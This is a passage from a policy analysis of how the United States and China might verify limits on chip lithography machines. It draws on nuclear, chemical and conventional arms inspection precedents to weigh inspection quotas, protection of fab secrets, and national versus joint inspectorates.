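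The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed by NATO and Warsaw Pact members in 1990, is closer to the lithography problem because its members had armies of very different sizes. It limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Each country had to accept inspections in proportion to its number of "objects of verification", which were mostly military units and depots with these weapons. Countries with large armies therefore received more inspections than countries with small ones under the same rule.

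The rate was 20% of the objects in the first 120 days, when inspectors were checking the opening declarations, and 10% a year while countries destroyed their surplus weapons. It rose to 20% again for the 120 days after the cuts, then settled at 15% a year. A lithography agreement could also begin with frequent inspections to establish the baseline and then reduce them. The treaty also allowed some challenge inspections outside declared sites, although the host could refuse them. A fair quota did not keep Russia in the treaty, which it left in 2023 after years of not taking part in inspections.

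Tying quotas to holdings gives countries an incentive to leave machines off their lists, because a shorter list means fewer inspections. Under a 10% rule, hiding 50 of 300 machines would cut the annual quota from 30 to 25. The United States and China could offset this by adding a fixed number of challenge inspections, perhaps five a year for each side, regardless of the declared fleet. Even a country that declared no EUV machines would then have to admit inspectors looking for one. With these additions, the fleet of 300 would receive 35 inspections a year and the fleet of 100 would receive 15.

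## What could a rival's inspectors learn inside a chip plant?

A country that accepted 35 inspections a year would let officials from its main rival see much that has nothing to do with counting machines. Chipmakers spend billions of dollars learning to make each generation of chips, and they keep much of what they learn secret because a patent would publish it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe the conflict between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

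The most valuable secrets in a chip plant are its process settings, such as the dose of light for each layer, the chemicals in the coating, and the gases and timings for etching. The process has hundreds of steps, and engineers can take years to find settings that work together. Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is the second most valuable secret, because a competitor could use it to estimate what each chip costs to make. The arrangement of the machines and any changes engineers have made to them rank third, followed by the names of suppliers and customers, and then the plant's true capacity.

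The most valuable items would be the hardest for a visitor to see. Wafers travel in closed boxes, the machines work behind panels, and the settings are in software. An inspector could learn the settings only from an unlocked screen, a stray document or a talkative engineer. Capacity is much easier to work out. If overhead carriers brought 12 boxes of 25 wafers to a machine in two hours, an inspector standing beside it would know it was exposing about 150 wafers an hour. Labels on chemical drums could reveal the suppliers.

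### Different secrets in each country

The manufacturing process is probably the most sensitive secret in an American fab. ASML sells much the same EUV machine to all its customers, so chipmakers differ mainly in how they use it. But China cannot buy an EUV machine and is trying to build one, so the United States would not want Chinese inspectors to see one with its panels off.

In Chinese fabs, the equipment may be more sensitive than the process. Inspectors might learn how well a Chinese-made machine works, or find imported ones that reached the fab through a broker. ASML knows who first bought each of its machines, so even a serial number could let American officials trace a resale and punish the broker.

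But inspectors need serial numbers to tell one machine from another. Washington could promise not to punish past purchases of any machine that China declares by a certain date. Or China could cover the maker's number and let inspectors attach a tag with a new one. That would protect the broker, but inspectors could no longer check China's list against ASML's deliveries.

### Spying and sabotage

Each government would also worry that the other was using inspections as cover for spying. Chinese officials would have good reason to remember the 1999 reports in American newspapers that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

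Knowing a plant's layout can also help someone attack it. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Its code matched the way the plant grouped its centrifuges, which was visible on a control-room screen in a photograph the Iranian president's office had published from his 2008 tour. Nobody has established that the attackers needed the photograph, but a foreign inspector could easily see as much as it showed.

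Fabs are easy to disrupt. In August 2018 a computer virus stopped production at several of TSMC's plants after staff connected a new machine without checking its software. That was an accident, but an inspector with an infected memory stick could do the same deliberately. Inspectors should therefore bring no electronics, and nothing they use should connect to the fab's network.

### Who should the inspectors be?

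ABACC's practice of borrowing inspectors from the nuclear industry would make these risks worse. One of its directors told Dunlap that ABACC's inspectors know the technical details of the plants they visit, while IAEA inspectors may not. For chips, the equivalent would be a lithography engineer from Intel inspecting a fab run by SMIC.

Argentina and Brazil had less to fear from this. Argentina's Pilcaniyeu plant enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion and Brazil's plants used centrifuges, so an Argentine engineer could not simply copy a Brazilian improvement. American and Chinese chipmakers use many of the same machines, so a setting that works well in one fab could be useful in another.

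Inspectors need to recognise lithography machines and their main parts, but they don't need to know how to run a chip process. Former service engineers from equipment makers and measurement specialists from national standards laboratories would be suitable. The two governments could bar them from working for a chipmaker for perhaps five years after their last visit. These inspectors would miss some clues that a process engineer would notice, such as a machine with an odd workload, but that is probably acceptable.

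Each host would also want to turn away inspectors it suspected of spying. States can refuse particular IAEA inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran used this right to bar several of the agency's most experienced enrichment specialists. A lithography agreement could limit each side to a few refusals a year, so that neither could exclude all of the other's skilled inspectors.

### Two hours' notice at the centrifuge hall

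Companies that built centrifuges had similar fears in the 1970s. At the Almelo plant in the Netherlands, IAEA inspectors were not allowed into the hall where the centrifuges ran. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from the American national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors could work outside the hall, but could not give any assurance from there that the plant was keeping to its declared enrichment.

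Disagreements like this held up a common approach for more than a decade, according to Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017). The project began in November 1980 and brought together the IAEA, Euratom and six countries with centrifuge technology: Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia. The first three were partners in the same enrichment business, but by late 1981 the British and Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors. American and Chinese negotiators should expect to need several years, since even allies and business partners found the subject this difficult.

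The American contribution examined many options between full access and none. *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981) considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and working arrangements for a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio, and narrowed them to ten strategies. In some, inspectors would walk the floor of the hall with radiation detectors. In others, they would take readings from the roof, from an overhead crane or through openings in the wall.

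Gordon and colleagues rejected having a plant employee carry a camera around the building while the inspectors waited outside, an arrangement that might appeal to a chipmaker. The employee could film the wrong item or misrepresent its location. The same objection applies to a video tour of a fab. Fixed cameras would be more reliable because inspectors would know where the cameras were pointing.

After two and a half years, the project settled on occasional unannounced visits to the hall, as Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, records. Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009), in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, describe how these work in practice:

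- Inspectors ask to enter within about two hours of notifying the national authority, typically 4 to 14 times a year.
- They look for changes to the pipework and for equipment that could add or remove uranium. They can also take radiation readings from the pipes and wipe surfaces for particles.
- They compare the hall with reference photographs. Because the photographs are sensitive, they stay at the plant in a cabinet that the IAEA and the national authority have both sealed.
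- They do not examine the inside of the centrifuges, and have no need to.

The IAEA advises plant designers to sort activities in the hall into those that inspectors perform, those they can watch and those the operator should conceal. It prefers to protect secrets by restricting where inspectors go, and allows curtains and covers only where that is not enough. In the same guidance, the IAEA acknowledges weaknesses in the 1983 approach. Some plants could now produce highly enriched uranium faster than the project's members had assumed, and the IAEA has developed extra checks, including instruments that measure flow and enrichment in the pipes.

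### The screens at Resende

ABACC's founders saw the agency as a way to protect secrets. Bernadino Campos, a former Brazilian naval officer and safeguards expert, compared it to cotton between two crystals, according to *“A verification cotton” between crystals*. ABACC was meant to sit between the national programmes and the IAEA, allowing inspection while easing fears of industrial espionage. But ABACC did not prevent a dispute between Brazil and the IAEA in 2004.

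Before opening its centrifuge plant at Resende, Brazil surrounded the machines with panels about two metres high. According to Arms Control Today, Brazil said the machines were up to 30% more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors would copy them if they could. Brazil offered to let inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, but the IAEA wanted to see more of the centrifuges.

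Squassoni and Fite report in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that Brazil's secret was a centrifuge design with two magnetic bearings instead of one, and that Brazil doubted it could cover the bearings within two hours of an inspector's call. They also mention persistent rumours that the panels hid a German or Pakistani design that Brazil had obtained covertly. A screen in a Chinese fab would raise similar suspicions, because it could hide either a Chinese invention or a smuggled part.

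*Science* magazine's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004) warned that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran and any other treaty member that built an enrichment plant. Brazil and the IAEA made progress by trying out the restrictions. On 19 October, three inspectors spent a day at the plant checking whether the screens would impede their work, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). They saw the pipes and valves, and inspectors returned in November. Nine days after the second visit, IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei announced an agreement in principle. He said it would permit "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

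Under the apparent compromise, Brazil could cover the bearings in the first of the plant's four sections, but had to redesign the centrifuge casings for the others. The IAEA's plan also called for extra surveillance where uranium gas entered and left the centrifuges. Relations have since relaxed, and the plant's operator and the navy's technology centre have sent speakers to the joint training course for ABACC and IAEA inspectors.

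Building the cover into the machine is a good idea for fabs too, and lithography machines already have casings. But the IAEA could accept a restricted view of the centrifuges because it could check the uranium and the pipes instead. If an agreement limited how finely a lithography machine could print, inspectors would have no such substitute, because the parts that determine this are inside the machine.

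### Managed access elsewhere

Negotiators call these limits on what inspectors may see "managed access," and the Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for it. During a challenge inspection, which one member requests because it suspects another of cheating, the host may put papers away, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also open only some rooms, which the inspectors choose at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

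The convention's inspectors also have chemical analysers with a "blinded" mode, in which the software reports only chemicals on an agreed list and does not identify the company's other products. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to ordinary chemical plants, so companies have plenty of experience admitting them. But no member asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, and only exercises have tested the rules for such inspections.

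The United States has prepared sites for foreign inspectors through the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program. Defense Department specialists walk the route an inspector would take through a military base or a contractor's factory, note what a visitor could learn from it, and suggest cheap remedies such as a cover or a different entrance. They also help sites rehearse for inspections. American chipmakers could use a similar service. The program suggests that the US government considers foreign inspection of sensitive industrial sites a manageable risk, at least when it wants the treaty.

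### One visit to one machine

The following example of a visit is hypothetical, inferred from these nuclear and chemical rules. American inspectors go to a Chinese fab to check one imported immersion machine. The agreement allows the machine but forbids certain upgrades. These are mainly better alignment sensors and a more precise stage (the part that moves the wafer), because Chinese fabs rely on multiple exposures that must line up to within a few nanometres.

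So that routine visits can be short, both sides first examine the machine once during maintenance, when its panels are off. They photograph the lens, the stage and the sensors, put numbered seals on them, and lock the photographs at the fab in a cabinet that neither side can open alone.

| Step | What inspectors see | What the host hides | Certainty lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the machine two hours before entry | The fab's declared list | Production plans and customers | The operator may change the software before they arrive |
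| Walk a marked route to it | The corridor and one machine | Other machines, screens and wafer traffic | A curtain may cover an undeclared machine |
| Read the tag and serial number | Which machine it is | Wafers, patterns and settings | They cannot tell what it has been printing |
| Open a panel, check the seals and compare the parts with the photographs | The outside of the main parts | The inside of those parts | Someone may have altered a part without breaking its seal |
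| Complete an agreed form | The entries on the form | Everything else, including the photographs | Experts at home cannot look for things the inspectors missed |

Two hours is too short for the operator to hide most changes to the hardware. The operator could clear the screens and remove the wafers in that time, but replacing a lens or a stage and getting the machine working again would take much longer. Software is harder to check, because an operator could turn off a forbidden feature before the inspectors arrived and turn it back on after they left.

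Inspectors could reduce the risk that curtains hide an undeclared machine by choosing at random which ones to look behind, as the chemical inspectors do with rooms. Suppose the fab has ten curtained bays and one contains an undeclared machine. If inspectors may look behind any two curtains, they have a 20% chance of finding it. Over four visits, with a new random choice each time, the chance rises to about 59%. They would need to see only enough to recognise the type of machine.

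Repairs would complicate inspections, because engineers would sometimes have to break a seal. The fab could report each repair and keep the old part for the inspectors' next visit, but the inspectors would not know for certain what had happened between visits. A machine that needed unusually frequent repairs would deserve more attention.

The inspectors might also want the machine to print a test pattern. If it printed more precisely than the agreement allowed, they would have proof of a violation. They would learn very little from a poor result, since the operator could have adjusted the machine to perform badly. The test could also reveal how well the fab had tuned the machine, which is a valuable secret. It would be better to keep the test for cases where inspectors already had grounds for suspicion, and to use an instrument that reported only a pass or a fail.

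The host would then need to know that the instrument recorded nothing else. Daley calls this "filterability", meaning that the inspected side should be able to check what a monitoring system collects, keeps and passes on. Nuclear agreements rely more on the inspectorate's good conduct. Britain's additional protocol, for example, requires the IAEA to take account of the need to protect "commercial, technological and industrial secrets" (UK government, 2024). The United States and China would probably want a stronger guarantee, so each could buy an identical instrument and take it apart before the visit.

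### Are fabs too sensitive for any rival?

Curtains and forms would not satisfy everyone. Daley points out that harmless-looking data can reveal more when combined, and that a government can store the data until it has better tools to analyse it. One form would confirm that a machine was in its place, but several years of forms, combined with satellite images and customs records, might reveal which fabs were struggling with repairs or preparing to expand. Inspectors would also meet the fab's staff, and an intelligence service might try to recruit some of them.

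Outsiders already know a good deal about fabs. ASML's service engineers work inside them, including in China. In 2023 analysts took apart a new Huawei phone and identified its processor as a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, without visiting the factory. The people who use process settings every day are best placed to steal them, and could take far more than an inspector would learn on a short escorted visit to one machine. In 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing information about TSMC's most advanced process, allegedly to help an equipment supplier.

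Inspections could be useful even if inspectors learned little that intelligence services don't already know, because governments are often unwilling to reveal how they know something. When American officials suspected that an ASML EUV machine was in China, they showed no evidence, and ASML and the Dutch government had no reason to believe them. Both sides could examine an inspector's completed form without exposing an informant or a wiretap.

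The case for a narrow visit is therefore fairly strong for imported immersion machines, because their maker already knows how they work and inspectors would not examine the fab's process. It is weaker for Chinese-made machines and for EUV machines in the United States, whose insides are secret from the other side. The two governments could agree to keep the panels closed on both kinds of machine and have inspectors check only the tags on the outside. Inspectors would also count the Chinese-made machines as they left the factory.

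Inspectors would then miss upgrades inside those machines. For now this would matter little in China, because its own immersion machines perform far worse than ASML's, but it would matter more as China's machines improved. The agreement could require the two sides to reconsider the rule once Chinese-made machines were printing advanced chips in quantity.

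## Should the two countries inspect each other or share an inspectorate?

The choice between mutual inspection and a shared inspectorate determines who judges whether a country has cheated. US government inspectors would report to Washington, which could decide for itself whether China had cheated. A joint agency would have to reach its own conclusion, and half of its managers might be Chinese. Argentina and Brazil faced the same choice in 1990 and changed their minds within a few months.

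### The plan that Argentina and Brazil dropped

Most of this account comes from Marco Marzo, now ABACC's secretary. According to *Dr. Marco Marzo*, a profile by the German verification research group VeSPoTec, he led Brazil's technical delegation in the negotiations with Argentina and later ran a safeguards division at the IAEA. He therefore knows both kinds of inspectorate firsthand, but he has spent much of his career at ABACC and tends to defend it.

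In *Afternoon Session*, a 1996 talk in Israel, Marzo recalled that Argentina and Brazil asked their safeguards experts in July 1990 to prepare a common system. The experts met five or six times that year. They assumed each country's nuclear commission would inspect the other's plants, and nobody mentioned a new organisation.

Fear of disputes over anomalies ended this plan, as Marzo recalled in a later interview quoted in *“A verification cotton” between crystals*. An anomaly can be as small as a drum of uranium with the wrong weight on its label. If a Brazilian official found one in Argentina and told Brasília, the government would have to either raise it, which would sound like an accusation, or keep quiet, which would look weak if the story came out.

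Brazil and Argentina also wanted a buffer between themselves and the IAEA, but they hesitated to go as far as Euratom and kept their national commissions. As a result, information passes through four levels: the operator, the national authority, ABACC and the IAEA. Marzo called this complicated but said it worked.

Argentina and Brazil briefly inspected each other directly. In January 1991, six months before they signed the agreement that created ABACC, they exchanged lists of their plants and nuclear material and began inspections. Marzo mentions no quarrel from those months. The governments seem to have abandoned direct inspection because they expected trouble, so their experience does not show that it would have failed.

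### Four designs

The United States and China could use national teams, set up a two-country agency, give a supranational body powers over both, or hand the work to a wider international organisation.

| Design | Who employs the inspectors | Who receives the findings | Who decides that there is a breach | What happens in a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National teams, as under New START | Each government | The same government | Each government, for itself | The two sides talk, and either may suspend the agreement or leave |
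| Two-country agency, like ABACC | Employers in each country, who lend them to the agency | The agency's secretariat, then its commission | The commission can demand a correction, but each government judges for itself | The commission makes no finding |
| Supranational body, like Euratom | The body itself | The body itself | The body, subject to appeal to a court | A majority vote or a judge settles it |
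| Wider organisation, like the IAEA | The organisation | Its director general, then its board | A board of member states | A majority vote settles the finding, but members may not agree on enforcement |

ABACC differs more from national inspection in routine matters than in a crisis. Its secretariat can resolve a labeling error without involving either government. But Marzo says the four members of its commission have been the heads of the two countries' nuclear bodies and officials of their foreign ministries, so both governments know about any problem that reaches the commission. A two-to-two split would prevent a finding, but both governments would still have the information. A government that believes the other has seriously broken a two-country treaty can generally suspend it without the agency's permission.

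How a body pays its staff may also affect their independence. In the 1990s the governments kept paying the inspectors' salaries, while ABACC paid for their travel and gave them a generous daily allowance. ABACC's own officers earned about twice as much as people in similar posts in their home countries, which Marzo thought helped them act independently. He said he had never felt pressure over his work from either government. He would have found it hard to say otherwise publicly, but ABACC's willingness to take problems to ministers, described below, is some evidence that this was true.

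### One untagged machine

Suppose inspectors in a Chinese fab look behind a randomly chosen curtain and find an immersion machine without a tag. The manager says the tag came off during a repair and someone forgot to report it. He may be telling the truth. The serial number, repair records and a count of unused tags would help inspectors tell a lost tag from a hidden machine.

If the inspectors are American officials, Washington hears about the machine that evening. It can check the serial number against ASML's records and its own intelligence overnight, and it can declare a breach without anyone else's agreement. Beijing then has to answer an accusation from its main rival. The two governments could discuss the accusation in a joint commission, as Washington and Moscow did under their arms control treaties, but neither could outvote the other.

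Such disagreements can last for years. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. A 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, and the two sides argued until 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the treaty. The United States had been free to make its accusation from the beginning, but the accusation, though correct, did not get the radar removed any sooner.

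In an agency modelled on ABACC, the American who found the machine would report to the secretariat, which would ask the Chinese authorities for the repair records. If these were convincing, the matter could end there. If the operator refused to hand them over, the agency would have to appeal to more senior officials. Marzo described a case in which ABACC's inspectors could reach no conclusion about a plant because its operator refused to give them some information. ABACC's secretary faxed the four members of the commission. The member from the foreign ministry of the country concerned told his minister, who told the president, who ordered the operator to cooperate. ABACC had the information within a week.

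Marzo contrasted this with the IAEA, whose board might not meet for three months and might then take years to resolve an anomaly. But ABACC's case went well because only the operator was resisting and the president wanted to comply. If Beijing itself had hidden the lithography machine, the messages would eventually reach the people who had hidden it. The commission could then split, with its Chinese members accepting the story about the repair and its American members rejecting it, and the agency would have nothing more to say.

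A body like Euratom would deal directly with the company that runs the fab. Its inspectors would seal the machine and demand the company's records, and its commissioners would vote on whether the company had broken the rules. The company could appeal to a court. This works in Europe partly because the European Commission has 27 members and decides by majority, so no government can block a decision alone. A US–China commission with equal numbers from each country would tie as easily as ABACC's.

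The United States and China would therefore need commissioners from elsewhere. Iran and the United States did something similar in 1981, despite their hostility, when they set up a claims tribunal in The Hague with three judges from each country and three from other countries. It has decided thousands of claims. Most were about money, though, and it is much harder to imagine Washington or Beijing letting a Swiss or Singaporean commissioner cast the deciding vote on its chip industry.

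In a wider organisation, the inspectors might come from any member country and would report to a director general, who would take cases to a board of governments. The Quadripartite Agreement, under which the IAEA inspects Argentina and Brazil alongside ABACC, has useful rules for such a board. Article 15 (Centre for International Law, *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991) lets the IAEA's board act without proving that a country has diverted uranium. The board need only find that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no uranium has been diverted, after giving the country a reasonable chance to reassure it. It can then report the country to the UN Security Council.

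Two other articles make it harder for a government to delay. Article 14 lets the board demand urgent action even while a dispute over the agreement continues. Article 22 sends most unresolved disputes to a tribunal of five arbitrators, but they cannot review the board's findings under Article 15. Under a similar rule, China would have to account for the untagged machine, and the inspectors would not have to prove what it had been printing.

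A board can still be slow to act. In 2019, IAEA inspectors took samples containing unexplained uranium particles from an undeclared site in Iran. The agency's board voted that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations in June 2025, by 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions. In a lithography case, the Security Council would be little help after such a vote, because the United States and China are permanent members and either could veto a resolution against itself.

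None of the four designs can force a great power to give up the machine. They differ mainly in how quickly the other government finds out, how many harmless cases can end quietly, and who would believe an accusation.

### What past treaties chose

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied how 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 organised inspections, using a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that records 99 ways of checking compliance under these treaties. They sorted inspectors into three groups: those the parties send to each other, those who work for an organisation the treaty created, and those who work for one that already existed. The last two groups count as institutional inspectors.

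Bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and institutional ones 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time.

These percentages seem to describe the 99 mechanisms and not the 33 treaties, because no share of 33 or fewer treaties rounds to 4.9%. If every mechanism is either bilateral or multilateral, all three figures fit only a split of 61 bilateral and 38 multilateral mechanisms. Of the bilateral mechanisms, 58 would use the parties' inspectors and three would use institutional ones. Of the multilateral mechanisms, 18 would use institutional inspectors. A treaty with many separate inspection provisions would then count many times, so a few long American–Soviet treaties may account for much of the 95%.

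Even if each treaty counted once, the figures would show what governments chose, not how well it worked. A design could be common in the database even if inspectors using it had missed serious cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union each had large intelligence services and a military that could supply inspectors, so they probably would have chosen national teams whether or not a joint agency would have done better. Multilateral treaties often create an institution because, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, hundreds of separate mutual inspections are hard to coordinate.

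There are also too few examples of the less common designs to judge them. Marzo (2025) lists only two regional safeguards systems in the world, Euratom's and ABACC's. The Euratom treaty dates from 1957, before the period the database covers.

Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras that transmit from a plant, eight to nine times as often as national ones. One explanation is that a permanent organisation can afford to install and maintain equipment for decades, but the subject of the treaty may matter as much. The IAEA watches material that sits in one place for years, and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests needs a worldwide network of 337 facilities. National teams can also watch a plant continuously, as the Americans who lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk did.

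A joint agency would probably help with surveillance under a lithography agreement. A Chinese fab might accept the agency's camera more readily than a US government camera, especially if Chinese technicians helped maintain it. Installing cameras would still take time. Four years after ABACC began inspecting, Marzo called surveillance one of its weak points because it lacked money and experience. ABACC's first surveillance system at a Brazilian enrichment plant depended on American support.

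### What the AI proposals choose

No published proposal chooses an inspectorate for lithography machines specifically, but several choose one for AI.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues combines a joint body with national inspection. The executive council, at first just the United States and China, would appoint and could recall the technical body's director general, who would serve a four-year term. The council would have to agree unanimously on any new action, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Both countries would also carry out their own checks. For example, a medium-sized AI training run could start only when American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing.

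The council also approves challenge inspections, so if the unanimity rule for new actions covers them, the country under suspicion could block an inspection of its own site. This is presumably unintended, because the draft says elsewhere that parties may conduct challenge inspections while they are bringing existing chips under monitoring. A final text should state that neither country can block them. The draft better handles urgent changes to some of its technical limits, which the director general can make at once and which lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. A similar rule could let the head of a lithography agency seal a suspicious machine for 30 days while the governments argue about it.

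*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a wider organisation. Its International AI Agency would grow out of the network of government institutes that test AI models, and would begin trial inspections of data centres only in its fifth phase. Like the IAEA, it would share the benefits of the technology as well as monitor compliance. Countries that did not meet its standards could not import advanced chips. That might persuade a country with no chip industry to comply, but it would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips. Its effect on China would shrink as Chinese chip production grows.

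Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want a new organisation, modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It would continuously monitor data such as electricity use and chip exports, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Its most original feature is that certain anomalies in the data would automatically start a challenge inspection, without any government requesting it, because governments have rarely been willing to accuse a country that a great power protects. For lithography, a missing tag could automatically lead to a second visit within a week.

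They argue that bilateral exchanges will be insufficient for AI, but they are thinking of a treaty with many members. An agreement between two countries on a few hundred large machines has more in common with the bilateral treaties in their database. It might also be easier to staff than an AI inspectorate. They note that international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The former service engineers who would suit a lithography inspectorate probably cost much less than AI engineers.

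AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* comes closest to proposing direct inspection. It suggests that the United States could slow its own AI development and offer China reciprocal audits, with inspectors examining whole laboratories to learn what research goes on there. The two governments could start these audits without first building an institution, which is a considerable advantage if they need to act quickly.

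### How strong is the case for direct inspection?

National teams would be faster than a joint agency, and each government would control its own. It could choose inspectors it trusted, use its intelligence to decide where to send them, and hear the results first. It would not depend on a commission that the other side could block.

A fab could not remove a large lithography machine during a week's delay like the one in Marzo's story, so speed matters less than it first appears. The fab could alter the machine's logs, but either national or shared inspectors could prevent that by sealing the machine and copying the logs before leaving.

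Control is a more serious problem, because the Chinese staff of a joint agency could warn a Chinese fab that inspectors were coming. ABACC faced the same risk. In the 1990s it had one Argentine and one Brazilian planning officer. Before an unannounced visit to Brazil's enrichment plant, the Argentine told Marzo, the Brazilian officer, only that it would happen within the next four weeks, and Marzo learned nothing more until it was over. A US–China agency could easily copy this arrangement, but it would also have to keep its travel bookings and computer systems separate.

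Direct inspection also removes only one of the ways the other side can block an inspection. China could not outvote the American inspectors in a commission, but its guards could still keep them out of the fab.

The main drawback of direct inspection is that harmless irregularities could turn into public quarrels, which also worried Argentina and Brazil. Suppose inspectors find ten irregularities in the first year, such as damaged tags and mistyped serial numbers, and each has a 5% chance of causing a quarrel. The chance of at least one quarrel is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a joint secretariat could settle most irregularities quietly and cut the risk from each to 1%, the chance would fall to about 10%. These numbers are invented, but irregularities would be common at the start, when neither side had much practice.

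A government that receives the findings alone may also suppress them. A president about to sign a trade deal might ignore a report of an untagged machine, then raise it a year later when relations were worse. That would be harder if both governments had received the same report on the same day.

The two countries would probably do best to combine the designs. A joint secretariat could carry out routine visits, with Americans inspecting in China and Chinese inspecting in the United States. It would send its full findings to both governments at once. Each government would also keep the right to send its own team on a few challenge inspections a year. A small panel with members from other countries could rule on simple facts, such as whether a machine had a valid tag, while the two governments decided the consequences.

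The challenge inspections would need a rule that works in a deadlock. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. In a council of two, nobody could vote, so every inspection would go ahead.

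## Would allies and other countries trust a US–China regime?

If only the United States and China sat on the council, every other government would have to rely on what those two told it. An agreement would need help from some of those governments, because Dutch and Japanese companies make the best lithography machines and most EUV machines are in Taiwan and South Korea. Outsiders distrusted both ABACC and Euratom, and that distrust eased only once the IAEA could check their work.

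### How outsiders came to accept ABACC

In the 1980s some observers in the United States and Western Europe feared that Argentina and Brazil might build a bomb together, according to *“A verification cotton” between crystals*. The fear had some basis, since Argentina was working on plutonium and Brazil on centrifuges, and together they would have had two routes to a weapon. Mutual inspection alone could not settle this fear.

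ABACC's intended role as a buffer against the IAEA was hardly reassuring either. ABACC was inspecting plants by 1992, but the Quadripartite Agreement took effect only in March 1994. Until then, outsiders had no inspectors of their own in plants that older IAEA agreements did not cover. After that, IAEA staff could watch ABACC's inspectors on joint visits, which probably helped end the three years of doubt that Marzo recalled. In the late 1990s the IAEA accepted that the same agreement also met Argentina's and Brazil's duties under the NPT.

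The Nuclear Suppliers Group took longer. In June 2011 its members agreed on conditions for selling technology that enriches uranium or extracts plutonium from used fuel. A buyer must have an additional protocol in force or, until it does, apply suitable safeguards with the IAEA, including "a regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear materials" that the IAEA's board has approved. The text does not name ABACC but clearly refers to it.

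Supporters of the additional protocol disliked this exception. It has no deadline, so Argentina and Brazil still don't need one 15 years later, although ABACC lacks the powers that a protocol would give the IAEA. The decision is weaker evidence of trust than it appears, because the group works by consensus and either country, as a member, could have blocked a rule that excluded it.

### The quarrel over Euratom

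Euratom caused a bigger dispute because it inspected West Germany. During the NPT negotiations in the 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies argued that Euratom amounted to self-inspection, with NATO members checking one another. They wanted the IAEA to carry out the inspections. The five Euratom members without nuclear weapons replied that they already accepted strict inspections and did not want a second set, especially since France would be exempt.

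In early 1967 the United States suggested giving Euratom three years to reach an arrangement with the IAEA, after which IAEA safeguards would apply automatically. The Europeans rejected the automatic deadline. When Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that August, they left the article on safeguards blank. The final wording lets countries make their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". The Europeans were able to keep Euratom, while the Soviet Union got the IAEA inspectors it wanted in West Germany.

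The five signed the NPT but would not ratify it until Euratom and the IAEA had settled the terms. In April 1973, Euratom, the IAEA and the five signed an agreement (IAEA document INFCIRC/193), as did Denmark and Ireland, which were new members of Euratom. The agreement took effect in 1977, almost nine years after the NPT opened for signature.

Under INFCIRC/193, Euratom collects and checks the operators' accounts, then passes them to the IAEA. The IAEA must use Euratom's findings but also verify them, partly through its own measurements. It was supposed to observe Euratom's inspectors rather than repeat their work wherever observation was enough. But an observer cannot independently confirm a reading from Euratom's instrument, and if both agencies measure the same drum, the operator has to stop work twice.

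In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom reduced duplication in their inspections through the New Partnership Approach. Under its principle of "one job, one person", an inspector from either agency could take a reading that both would use. The agencies also shared instruments, laboratories and training, but still drew separate conclusions. The IAEA had good reason to save effort in Europe, because it had just discovered how much Iraq had hidden from it and needed its inspectors elsewhere.

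Japan waited until 1976 to ratify the NPT, partly because it wanted terms as good as Euratom's. Its own safeguards agreement gave its national inspectors a role comparable to that of Euratom's inspectors. Countries that joined a lithography agreement later would probably also want terms as good as those of the first members. For example, if the United States and China let each other keep certain panels closed, South Korea would ask for the same.

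### The countries that make and host the machines

Nobody has proposed an inspection regime for lithography machines to the governments below, and none of them seems to have taken a public position on one. The probable concerns described here are inferences from what their companies do and recent disputes over export controls.

| | Role | Probable concern |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML makes all commercial EUV machines and most immersion machines | Control over its own export policy and ASML's customer records |
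| Germany | Zeiss supplies ASML's optics, and Trumpf its EUV lasers | Costs for suppliers that had no say in the rules |
| Japan | Nikon makes immersion machines and Canon makes other types | The same rules for its companies as for ASML |
| South Korea | Samsung and SK Hynix run EUV fabs at home and memory fabs in China | Having one company's machines fall under two national limits |
| Taiwan | TSMC had more than half of all EUV machines in 2023 | Admitting Chinese inspectors, or signing a text that calls it part of China |

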